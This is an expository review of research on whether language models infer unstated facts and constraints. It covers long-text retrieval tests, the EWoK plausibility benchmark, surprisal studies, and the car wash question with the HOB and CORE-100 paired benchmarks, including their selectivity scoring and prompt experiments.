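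A third method worked much better. Banerjee and colleagues had a language model read the question together with each candidate passage and score how well they fit. For one-step questions, this method ranked the right sentence first at every length. For two-step questions in a million characters of one haystack, it cut the text the search had to return from 217,152 characters to 21,372. Reading the question alongside the right sentence apparently lets a model make a connection that comparing separate lists of numbers misses.

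### Unstated premises in software decisions

Needles are artificial, but people also leave such links unstated in ordinary documents. Software teams often keep short records of their design decisions, and a later decision may depend on an earlier one without mentioning it. In record 9 of one British government project, the team decided to save every edition of a document in the application's own database. That makes sense only because the team had decided in record 2 that the application would have one. If the team reversed the earlier decision, it would have to reconsider record 9, even though record 9 never mentions record 2.

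In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) gave models 60 records, each with a list of up to 40 earlier ones, and asked which earlier decisions each record depends on. They hid the record numbers so that a model couldn't just follow references. For 11 of the 61 premises in the answer key, fewer than half the words in the premise's title appeared in the later record.

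Word matching found none of the 11, which was almost inevitable because the program selected a record only if about 86% of its title words appeared in the later record. Comparing meanings found one. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single specialized chip, found 8.3 on average over three runs, or 10 when it reasoned first. GLM-5.3, a much larger model, found 9.

Models can find more premises just by suggesting more records, so Sandulu and colleagues let the word-matching program make as many suggestions as Qwen3.8-27B did. Of the premises that the later record doesn't refer to at all, the program found 33% and the model found 67%. When the model reasoned, it suggested more records, and the figures rose to 52% for the program and 94% for the model.

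With only eleven premises, the margin of error on Qwen3.8-27B's score of 8.3 extends from about half of them to all of them. Two Claude models wrote the answer key, although a person who checked 32 of the premises mostly agreed with them on which were unstated. The records are public, so the models may have seen them in training. When Qwen3.8-27B was wrong, it had usually picked a record on the same topic as the later one, which suggests it sometimes relied on general resemblance.

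### Missing knowledge or a failed search?

The models in the software study chose from a short list. In a haystack test, a model has to find the relevant sentence before connecting it with the question, so a wrong answer has several possible causes. The model may not know that the opera house is in Dresden. It may know this but fail to find the sentence, or it may find the sentence but fail to use it properly because the input is so long.

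The base score helps to rule out the first cause. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.7 on two-step questions in short texts but 25.9 at 32K, and its knowledge of geography does not change with the length of the text.

Several experiments support the second cause. Two of them raised models' scores without giving the models any new facts about the world. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) changed only how a model represents the distance between words, so that sentences the model already rated as relevant counted as closer to the question. Without any further training, the average NoLiMa score of a small Qwen model rose from 28.5 to 46.1. Pardawala and colleagues got a similar result by cutting the text. A small Gemini model answered 0.57% of their questions correctly when it read the whole text, and 27.43% after another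 program had removed most of the irrelevant sentences.

The length of the text matters as well as the distance between the needle and the question. Modarressi and colleagues kept the needle at the same distances from the question, within the last 2,000 tokens, and lengthened the text before it. Llama 3.3 70B got fewer two-step questions right. They conclude that the model has trouble picking out a sentence that shares no words with the question when there is more text to compare it with.

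*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also provides evidence for the third cause. Du, Tian and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into exam questions until they were 30,000 tokens long. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the essential information word for word for 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell in similar tests even when the inserted text was only spaces. The drop varies a lot between models, and GPT-4o lost only one point on the same kind of question with 30,000 spaces inserted.

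A score from a long text is hard to interpret without one from a short text. On two-step questions at 32K tokens, Command R+ and Llama 3.1 8B both scored 3.8. In short texts, Command R+ scored 90.0 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.9, so Command R+ mostly failed because of length, while Llama 3.1 8B also got many questions wrong in short texts. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) gives NoLiMa scores between 3.78 and 54.54 for five small open models at 32K, but those scores alone can't show which models lacked the necessary facts and which failed to find the relevant sentence. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, found that the rankings of 26 models changed between 128K and a million tokens, and recommends that researchers always state the lengths they tested.

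A passage of 250 tokens may mention only one or two people, so a model can often name the right one even if it has learned nothing about Dresden. NoLiMa's base scores make it unlikely that the best models lacked the necessary facts, but the evidence would be stronger if every short passage included several people living next to different landmarks.

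## Can a model tell a likely situation from an unlikely one when the words are nearly the same?

A model has nothing to search for in a text of only a sentence or two. Researchers can also test it on such a text without asking a question, by writing a plausible and an implausible version of a situation and checking which one the model assigns a higher probability. Others had already done this with the two candidate nouns in a Winograd schema.

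The probability of a sentence is a product with one factor per word, which quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

$$\log p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

With base-10 logarithms, a word that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming next adds −3 to the sentence's total. The total is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence.

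The total depends on how common the words are as well as on what they describe. These invented scores show how that can go wrong:

| Sentence | Rosa | stirred | the | last word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa stirred the bouillabaisse | −4 | −3 | −0.5 | −6 | −13.5 |
| Rosa stirred the house | −4 | −3 | −0.5 | −5 | −12.5 |

The model gives the absurd sentence ten times the probability of the sensible one because "house" is a common word and "bouillabaisse" is rare. It may still have learned that people stir soup. "House" is far more than ten times as common as "bouillabaisse" in English, so "stirred" has evidently reduced the difference, but not enough to make the sensible sentence more probable.

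### Two contexts and two targets

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, solved this problem by scoring the same sentence in two contexts. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns either left or right. The target sentence says that the piano is now right of Ali, or that it is left of Ali. Turning left puts the piano on Ali's right. Suppose a model gives these (again invented) scores:

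| Context | "The piano is right of Ali" | "The piano is left of Ali" |
|---|---|---|
| Ali turns left | −8.0 | −7.0 |
| Ali turns right | −9.0 | −6.5 |

This model finds "left" more probable in both contexts, perhaps because it is the more common word in such sentences. Comparing the two targets after a left turn would therefore count as an error. Ivanova and colleagues instead compare the scores within each column. If $T_1$ is the target that fits context $C_1$, and $T_2$ the one that fits $C_2$, a model gets full marks when

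$$p(T_1 \mid C_1) > p(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad\text{and}\quad p(T_2 \mid C_2) > p(T_2 \mid C_1).$$

The invented model passes both comparisons. Its general preference for "left" affects both scores in a column equally, so it cancels out. A model that gets only one comparison right receives half a point, and guessing gives 50%.

Crossing contexts with targets doesn't remove associations between them. In another item, one person is polite or rude to another, and the target says that the first person is respecting or insulting the second. A model could solve it by linking "rude" with "insulting". To test how well such links alone can solve the items, Ivanova and colleagues tried a simple program that adds up numerical representations of the words, ignoring their order. It scored only 39%. In many items, both contexts contain the same words in a different order, which changes, for example, which of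 two people pays the other a salary, so the program can't tell the contexts apart.

The benchmark, called EWoK, has 4,374 items in 11 domains. A program generated them from templates with slots for names, objects and places. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and collected 12,480 measurements from people, who rated how much sense each combination made. People scored 95.1%. The best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80.1%, and the worst, phi-1, scored 52.2%. Results varied a lot by domain:

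| Domain | Example of what an item tests | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being rude is insulting | 85.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Material dynamics | People fold fabric and pour liquid | 81.6% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Physical dynamics | A rolling object rotates | 70.6% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Agent properties | Liking one thing less means preferring the other | 68.3% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
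| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, B is right of A | 61.5% | 74.9% | 95.8% |

Differences in word frequency and sentence length did not fully explain these gaps. Every model scored below people overall, but phi-1.5 scored higher than people on physical dynamics, which has only 75 items. Many people also wrongly accepted that a bakery north of Chao would be south of Chao after Chao turned around.

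Phi-2 scored between 69.6% and 77.1% on five versions of the benchmark with different names and objects in the templates, although these changes should make no difference. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore mean little.

### Asking the model directly

Ivanova and colleagues also turned the items into questions for the models. A model either rated a scenario from 1 to 5 or chose which of two contexts made more sense. Nearly all the models did worse this way than when the researchers compared probabilities.

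Some models gave the same rating to almost everything. Llama 3 70B scored 77.5% with probabilities, but its ratings put both pairs in the right order only 58.8% of the time, counting ties as wrong. For MPT-7B, the figures were 73.3% and 2.1%, so it had information about these situations that its ratings did not reveal. A direct question also requires a model to follow instructions and use a rating scale, which is hard for a small model. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the advantage of probabilities may not hold for newer ones.

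### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Another way to control for rare words is to use the same words in both sentences. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, swapped the two participants in an event. "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher", which is impossible. "The nanny tutored the boy" became "The boy tutored the nanny", which is merely unlikely. They counted how often each of five models gave the more plausible version a higher score:

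| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |

In every impossible event, a lifeless thing did something only a living being can do, so the models may have just learned to avoid that pattern. Kauf and colleagues checked this with sentences in which a person always acts on a thing, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The models averaged 89% on these, compared with 96% on the impossible events, so unlikely events seem to be harder even when the one acting is always a person.

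A few of the items were questionable. In one, an orderly assisting a dentist was supposed to be the likely version, but people found it slightly less plausible than a dentist assisting an orderly. But three of the five models also preferred "The child scolded the principal" to "The principal scolded the child", and people had no doubt that the principal scolding the child was more plausible.

Kauf and colleagues suggest that the cause is reporting bias, people's tendency to write about the unusual and leave out what everybody expects. A boy tutoring his nanny makes a better story than the reverse, so people may write about it more often than its rarity would warrant, but almost nobody writes about a laptop buying a teacher.

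The high scores on impossible events may also partly reflect easier cues, since the possible event in those pairs was also typical. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared impossible events with events that are possible but strange. For example, an explorer could conceivably give a car a parking ticket and a brake could not, but brakes are more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, every model tested preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin. The models did much better when the word that made the event impossible was unrelated to the context, as when a stamp gives the ticket.

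Michaelov and colleagues tested a series of similar models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and none, whatever its size, rose above chance on the hardest pairs at any point in training. These models had been trained only to predict text, not to answer questions. The result shows that related words strongly affect a model's predictions, but a chat model might well say no if asked whether a brake can write a parking ticket.

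### Choosing between two possible readings

Readers also use plausibility to interpret ambiguous sentences. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, studied Turkish sentences such as one about the bodyguard of a fashion model "who ran away from reporters". Grammatically, either person could have run away, but most readers would pick the fashion model, because celebrities avoid reporters and bodyguards rarely need to.

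Karakaş used 40 such sentences. In half of them, world knowledge favoured the owner or employer (here the fashion model), and in the other half, the person or thing belonging to them (here the bodyguard). Separate plausibility ratings confirmed this split. Karakaş excluded 16 unusually fast or slow participants, leaving 86 native speakers, who read each sentence under time pressure and answered a question about who was meant. For each of three language models, Karakaş compared the average log-probability per token of two short continuations, each of which fitted only one reading.

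| Share choosing the "bodyguard" reading | When knowledge favours it | When knowledge favours the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Turkish | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 90% | −20 points |

The human effect is large and reliable. The models' results are much less certain because they rest on few sentences. DeepSeek's ten points are only two sentences out of 20, and Qwen3 had only ten sentences of each kind. None of the differences in the models' choices was statistically significant. Qwen3's underlying scores did differ significantly, but in the wrong direction.

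The comparison also lacks EWoK's main safeguard, because the two continuations have to be worded differently. Averaging over tokens corrects for differences in length but not for rare words. Two of the models are small, and Karakaş did not test the strongest models for Turkish. The study is good evidence that people use plausibility here, but weaker evidence that language models in general do not.

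### Surprise as a sign of an unstated action

Researchers can also look at single words. The surprisal of a word is a measure of how unexpected it is:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal measures how unlikely a word is to come next. A word with a one-in-eight chance has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a less likely word has more. Surprisal might show whether a model fills in what a text leaves out. For example, "The secretary began the memo" does not say what the secretary began to do, so a reader fills in "typing" or "writing". In eye-tracking experiments, people had more trouble with "the memo" after "began" than after "typed". Psychologists have taken this as a sign that the readers were working out the missing action.

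Gu (2022), in *Measure More, Question More*, looked for the same effect in five versions of GPT-2 and at first seemed to find it. In 36 sets of sentences, "the memo" had a higher surprisal after "began" than after "typed" or "read". Surprisal did not differ reliably between "typed" and "read", even though secretaries are more likely to type memos than read them, so the effect did not seem to come from unusual actions.

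Gu then tried sentences in which a boy started or saw a fight or a puzzle. Only "started the puzzle" leaves out an action. But in four of the five models, "the puzzle" was about as surprising after "saw" as after "started". For the larger models, things like puzzles were simply less predictable than events like fights. In a third set of sentences, "the article" was even more surprising after "astonished" than after "began". An article can't be astonished, so the models may have been treating "began the article" as a milder mistake of the same kind. Gu concludes that these factors can fully explain the original result.

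### Does a low probability mean that a model rejects a sentence?

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, gave eight models sentences about a man craving a glass of cold water, and then changed the phrase "cold water". Phrases like "cold laptops", which nobody can drink, raised surprisal most, even more than ungrammatical ones like "water cold". Phrases like "cold tears", which are odd but drinkable, raised it about as much as the bad grammar did. Surprisal alone therefore can't show whether a model has detected an impossible event, a strange one or a grammatical error.

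In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) make a more basic objection, that a model's probabilities describe what people are likely to say rather than what is likely to be true. They cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model also has to divide its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads".

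Even people's likelihood ratings don't capture everything they know about an event. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

Carefully matched pairs remove some irrelevant influences on a sentence's probability, but not all. EWoK's design largely removes the effect of general habits of speech, because it compares the same sentence in two contexts. If people mention green bananas disproportionately often, the sentence becomes more probable in both contexts and the effect cancels out. Habits that depend on the context do not cancel out. After reading that Rosa's soup burned, people hardly need to be told that it tasted bad, so a model might give that sentence a low probability because it is obvious. A wrong ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. A correct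 ranking shows that the context changed the model's prediction in the right direction, though an association between words may have been enough.

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state how likely an event is. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares that approach with surprisal in newer models, using 2,354 everyday situations. In one, Anahita thanks her boss, and the question is how likely it is that she means it, or that she is in tears. The researchers got an answer from surprisal by inserting each possible rating, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and checking which one made the event least surprising.

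They tested 28 combinations of model and method and measured agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4, when it reasoned before answering, scored above 0.4 for both typical events (0.43) and atypical events (0.51). The best result therefore came from a direct question, unlike in EWoK. But they did not test GPT-5.4 with surprisal, so the study does not show which method would suit it better.

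Part of the disagreement probably comes from the events. At least two of three people called the typical event likely and the atypical one unlikely in only 36% of the situations the researchers had generated. Many of the others must have been borderline. The agreement scale also gives low values when most answers fall into one category, which tends to happen when nearly every event in a group is typical. But individual models were also inconsistent. When Chi and colleagues asked about the same events again after a line of dialogue, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave the same rating more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event.

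The dialogues also tested what people conclude when somebody mentions the obvious. If a friend says that Anahita thanked her boss, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!", listeners tend to infer that she usually doesn't. They do not infer this from a plain "She meant it." Mentioning an atypical event, such as Anahita being in tears, instead leads people to conclude that it is more common for her than they had thought. Six of the 28 combinations showed both effects reliably, and four of those were larger models that reasoned first.

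## Does the answer change when the unstated fact no longer applies?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This requirement is an unstated constraint, a condition that an answer has to meet although the question doesn't mention it.

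The question spread quickly, and within days the software company Opper put it to 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that only 11 chose driving when Opper asked once. When Opper asked each model ten times, five always chose driving, 15 sometimes did, and 33 never did.

Opper had the firm Rapidata offer the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the models chose it more often over ten attempts. The human figure probably understates what people know about car washes, since some may have tapped a button without reading closely.

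Opper also required the models to give a reason. Those that chose walking mostly wrote that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. But some of the reasons for driving were no better. Perplexity's model Sonar argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. Its answer counted as correct. When Opper asked ten more times, Sonar made the same argument each time but concluded that one should walk.

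### Changing the errand

Sonar's reasoning showed why it answered "drive", but the answer alone would not have. A model that answers "drive" may have inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may just tend to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, distinguish these two explanations by changing the errand. If someone wants to pick up a gift card at the car wash, the car isn't needed, and walking makes more sense for such a short trip. A model that recommended driving because the car had to be there should change its answer, while one that simply favours driving will still recommend it.

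Li and colleagues place their method in the tradition of contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and others proposed in 2020. To make a contrast set, people who know a benchmark well make small edits to its questions or passages, usually ones that change the correct answer. They then check whether a model's answers change too. In Rosa's story, replacing "full of smoke" with "full of guests" would change the best explanation for the pizza.

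Winograd schemas and EWoK also use pairs, but the two versions mostly require the same knowledge. Both versions of the trophy sentence, for example, depend on the same fact about containers. In the car wash example, a reader needs a fact for one errand but has to disregard it for the other.

### How the scores work

Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires, such as driving, when the constraint applies. Let $p_R$ be how often it chooses the same action after an edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

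$$S = p_A - p_R$$

The model can make two kinds of error. Under-activation, at a rate of $1 - p_A$, means missing a constraint that applies. Over-activation, at a rate of $p_R$, means acting on one that doesn't. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

A model that always outputs "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$. It gets every question about washing a car right, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

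Real models are in between. In the most careful of the paper's three studies, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action the constraint requires every time the constraint applied, and 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is $1.00 - 0.18 = 0.82$, and its balanced accuracy is 0.91. GPT-5.4 chose that action 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is 0.805. Testing GPT-5.4 only on questions where the constraint applied would have given an accuracy of 92%.

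Subtracting balanced accuracy from $p_A$ shows when that figure is too generous:

$$p_A - \frac{1 + S}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

Whenever a model over-activates more often than it under-activates, its ordinary accuracy is higher than its balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two rates.

Selectivity weights both errors equally, although one often matters more in practice. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, while someone who drives 50 meters for a gift card only wastes a little fuel. A person asking for advice might reasonably prefer a model that answers "drive" too often. But both errors help show whether the model inferred why the car was needed.

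### How far is too far to walk?

The first study measures what makes a model choose walking. Li and colleagues used seven open models, which researchers can run on their own computers, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". For example, a score of 4.9 means "walk" is about 134 times as probable.

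They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, in 14 steps, and did the same with a trip to a coffee shop. With the coffee shop, the answer should depend on the distance. With the car wash, it should be "drive" at every distance. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Car wash at 10 m | Coffee shop at 10 m | Drives to the car wash from | Drives to the coffee shop from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
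| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Six of the seven models preferred to walk to the car wash when it was close, and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Choosing to walk is a mistake even at a short distance, because the car has to be there. Every model was more willing to drive to the car wash than to the coffee shop, but the errand only shifted the distance at which the model switched. The curves relating distance to the preference for driving also had similar shapes for the two errands, with a correlation of at least 0.80 for every model. That similarity alone would not be a mistake, because a person who knows that the car has to be there might still be more certain about driving 10 kilometers than 10 meters.

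GPT-OSS-120B is the exception, and it chose driving for all six wordings of the car wash question. But changing the destination from the coffee shop to the car wash had no more effect on it than on some of the models that failed. The change lowered its score by 2.5 on average, compared with 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B, which got all six wordings wrong. The main difference is that GPT-OSS-120B barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so its correct answers are due in large part to a general tendency to choose driving.

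The result also depends on the method. These models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. In Opper's run, where models wrote a reason and the wording was slightly different, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once in ten attempts.

Li and colleagues also replaced either the errand or the distance in the question to see which mattered more. The distance usually did, but the ratio of its effect to the errand's ranged from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and the replacement. They therefore treat the ratio only as a rough ranking.

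Models handled some other constraints better. When the question was how to get a large purchase home, four of six models never chose carrying it, at any distance from 50 meters to 50 kilometers. When a cheaper shop could not provide the service the person needed, five of the six never chose that shop, at any price. But two small models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, chose having one person move a 400 to 600 pound object alone, even when this saved only a minute.

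### HOB and its loose pairs

The second study uses the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts about everyday decisions. In each scenario, an obvious cue favours one option, which may be nearer, quicker or cheaper, or have a name that sounds right for the job. An unstated constraint rules that option out. The constraint is active in 142 prompts, and another 141 are rewrites without it. The rest vary the strength of the cue, state more of the constraint, or contain no conflict.

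Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. They were right 84.2% of the time when the constraint applied and 73.9% when it didn't. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 80.8% and 51.9%. OpenAI's two open models did worse when the constraint applied. GPT-OSS-120B was right 70.6% of the time when it applied and 87.2% when it didn't.

Models missed the constraint more often when the cue was stronger. In 19 scenarios that had all three strengths, average accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. But part of this difference has little to do with the constraint. In the weak version of the car wash question, the car wash is about two miles away, and many people would drive that far for any errand.

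The pairs in HOB also differ in too many ways. In one pair, the first version is about washing a car before a road trip and the second is about a gift card for a friend's birthday, so a model could change its answer because of the trip or the birthday. The two versions differ in length by ten words on average. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the models' free-form answers. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with it on only 75% and 87% of answers to prompts without the constraint, compared with 89 to 97% of the other answers.

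Li and colleagues use HOB only to show that the problem occurs in many kinds of situations. They built a stricter benchmark to measure individual models.

### CORE-100 and its close pairs

CORE-100 has 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ in only one relevant fact. In an invented example in the same style, a person is going to the shop across the street to have new tires *fitted to* their car in one version and *priced for* it in the other. The two versions differ in length by at most two words.

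Twenty-two trained volunteers, paid $35 an hour, checked the scenarios. Five of them answered each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five preferred one action with the constraint and at least four preferred the other without it. Two people also compared the versions side by side to confirm that only the constraint differed.

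The researchers started with 141 candidate scenarios, excluded 24, and discarded another 17 that failed the last round of checks. They excluded one about taking a watch to a jewelry store because many jewelry stores replace batteries, and one about swimming across a river with one's belongings because raters found it implausible.

Each model answered every version seven times by choosing one of two options. Since the answer was always one of two labels, a simple program could score it:

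| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Rank by $p_A$ | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
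| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |

All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so accuracy with the constraint overstates how well each one performs. It is higher than balanced accuracy by 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 and by 0.11 for GPT-5.4. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which mostly under-activated on HOB, over-activated more often than it under-activated on these closer pairs.

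The ranking also changes. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. But the evidence for this is weaker, because the four most selective models are within 0.06 of each other, and with only 100 scenarios a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The raters' selectivity was 0.867, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. They chose the constraint's action 96.5% of the time when it applied and 9.8% of the time when it didn't, so even a careful person would not score 1. Their score is probably too high for a fair comparison, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios. New raters would probably disagree more often.

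The following counts use each model's most frequent answer to each version of a scenario. GPT-5.4 was right on both versions of 63 scenarios. In 29, it chose the constraint's action both times, and in the other 8, it ignored the constraint both times. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on both versions of 81 scenarios and chose the constraint's action both times in the other 19. Only Llama 4 Scout got both versions of any scenario wrong. In nearly all the failures, therefore, the edit did not change the model's usual answer, as with the RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues tested on Winograd schemas.

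### Which constraints models miss

The car wash question is an example of a presence constraint, which means that something has to be at the destination. Both benchmarks also cover four other kinds. Averaged over the ten models, these are the error rates on CORE-100:

| Constraint | Example | Missed when it applies | Acted on when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 27% | 19% |
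| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 8% | 21% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire can't be driven | under 1% | 22% |
| Scope | A gas station doesn't repair tires | under 1% | 21% |
| Procedure | The store has already closed | under 1% | 28% |

Over-activation is similar for all five kinds of constraint, but most of the missed constraints concern presence. GPT-5.4 chose the right action every time for the other four kinds but only 47% of the time for presence. Llama 4 Scout chose it 28% of the time for presence. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

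Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, though there were only 16 such scenarios. Nearly all their remaining errors were over-activation, which the original car wash question cannot reveal.

A general preference for one kind of action can't fully explain GPT-5.4's results. It missed about half the presence constraints that applied. Across all kinds of constraints, it was also more likely than any other model except Llama 4 Scout to act on one that didn't apply. Making it more cautious would reduce the first error and probably increase the second.

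CORE-100 also includes versions that state the constraint, and versions with a neutral clause of about the same length in its place. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%. The neutral clause left it at 81%, so the improvement came from the information and not just from the extra text. Claude Opus 4.6 could not improve because it had already chosen correctly every time.

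### Do prompts help?

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested whether telling a model to think about what the errand requires keeps it from overlooking the car. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times per prompt. The model never answered the plain question correctly. It was right 85% of the time when the prompt told it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in order, but only 30% of the time when the prompt instead gave details about the user's car and where it was parked. With all the additions together, it was right every time.

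Jo didn't include an errand that could be done without the car, so a prompt that made the model say "drive" to everything would have scored just as well. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found that models averaged 40% on brainteasers with unstated physical constraints, but it also didn't include versions in which the constraint was absent.

Li and colleagues tested four prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. One told the model to think step by step. One told it to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and another to break the goal into steps or resources. The last told it to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. These are the changes in selectivity:

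| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |

The first three prompts made little difference, and half of the changes were negative. Only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal remained statistically significant after correction for twelve tests.

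The last prompt nearly gives away what the test is about, so the researchers analysed it separately. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 was about as accurate as before when the constraint applied, but when it didn't, the model wrongly chose the action the constraint would have required 31 percentage points more often. Testing only questions where the constraint applied would have missed this increase in errors.

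Asking the model to list conditions had looked more successful on HOB, where an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right in all ten attempts. Llama 4 Scout's score improved from 51.2% to 57.8% over all 500 prompts, but fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the prompts where the constraint applied. The overall gain came from the prompts without the constraint, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

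Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the prompt made the model worse at noticing the constraint, but it also made the model much less likely to act on constraints that didn't apply. The average of the two figures rose by about ten points, so under paired scoring the prompt was an improvement.

GPT-5.4 improved by 10.6 points on the half of HOB with the constraint and by 12.1 points on the half without it. On CORE-100, the same kind of prompt made the model less selective. The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and the researchers can't say which of these differences explains the discrepancy.

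### When the grader knows the constraint

A grader's instructions often say what a question is meant to test. With paired questions, this can lead the grader to mark correct answers wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers twice and compared its grades with the simple scoring program's.

In one round, GPT-5.4 received only the question, the correct answer and the response, and it agreed with the program on all 480 responses. In the other round, it also received a description of the constraint, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", even for versions where the constraint no longer applied. It agreed with the program on only 25 of the 120 responses to those versions, but on all 360 responses to the others.

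Of those 120 answers, 96 were correct, and GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 as wrong. It therefore counted 119 wrong answers (99%), when the models had over-activated in 24 cases (20%). Giving the grader instructions that fit each version avoids the problem, as does having a program check which option the model chose.

Faulty grading may help explain a very different result from some of the same researchers. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested ten models with four similar prompts in May 2026, on an earlier set of 100 scenarios. All four prompts made the results much worse. For example, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to think step by step raised its over-activation by 0.40, compared with only 0.01 on the final CORE-100.

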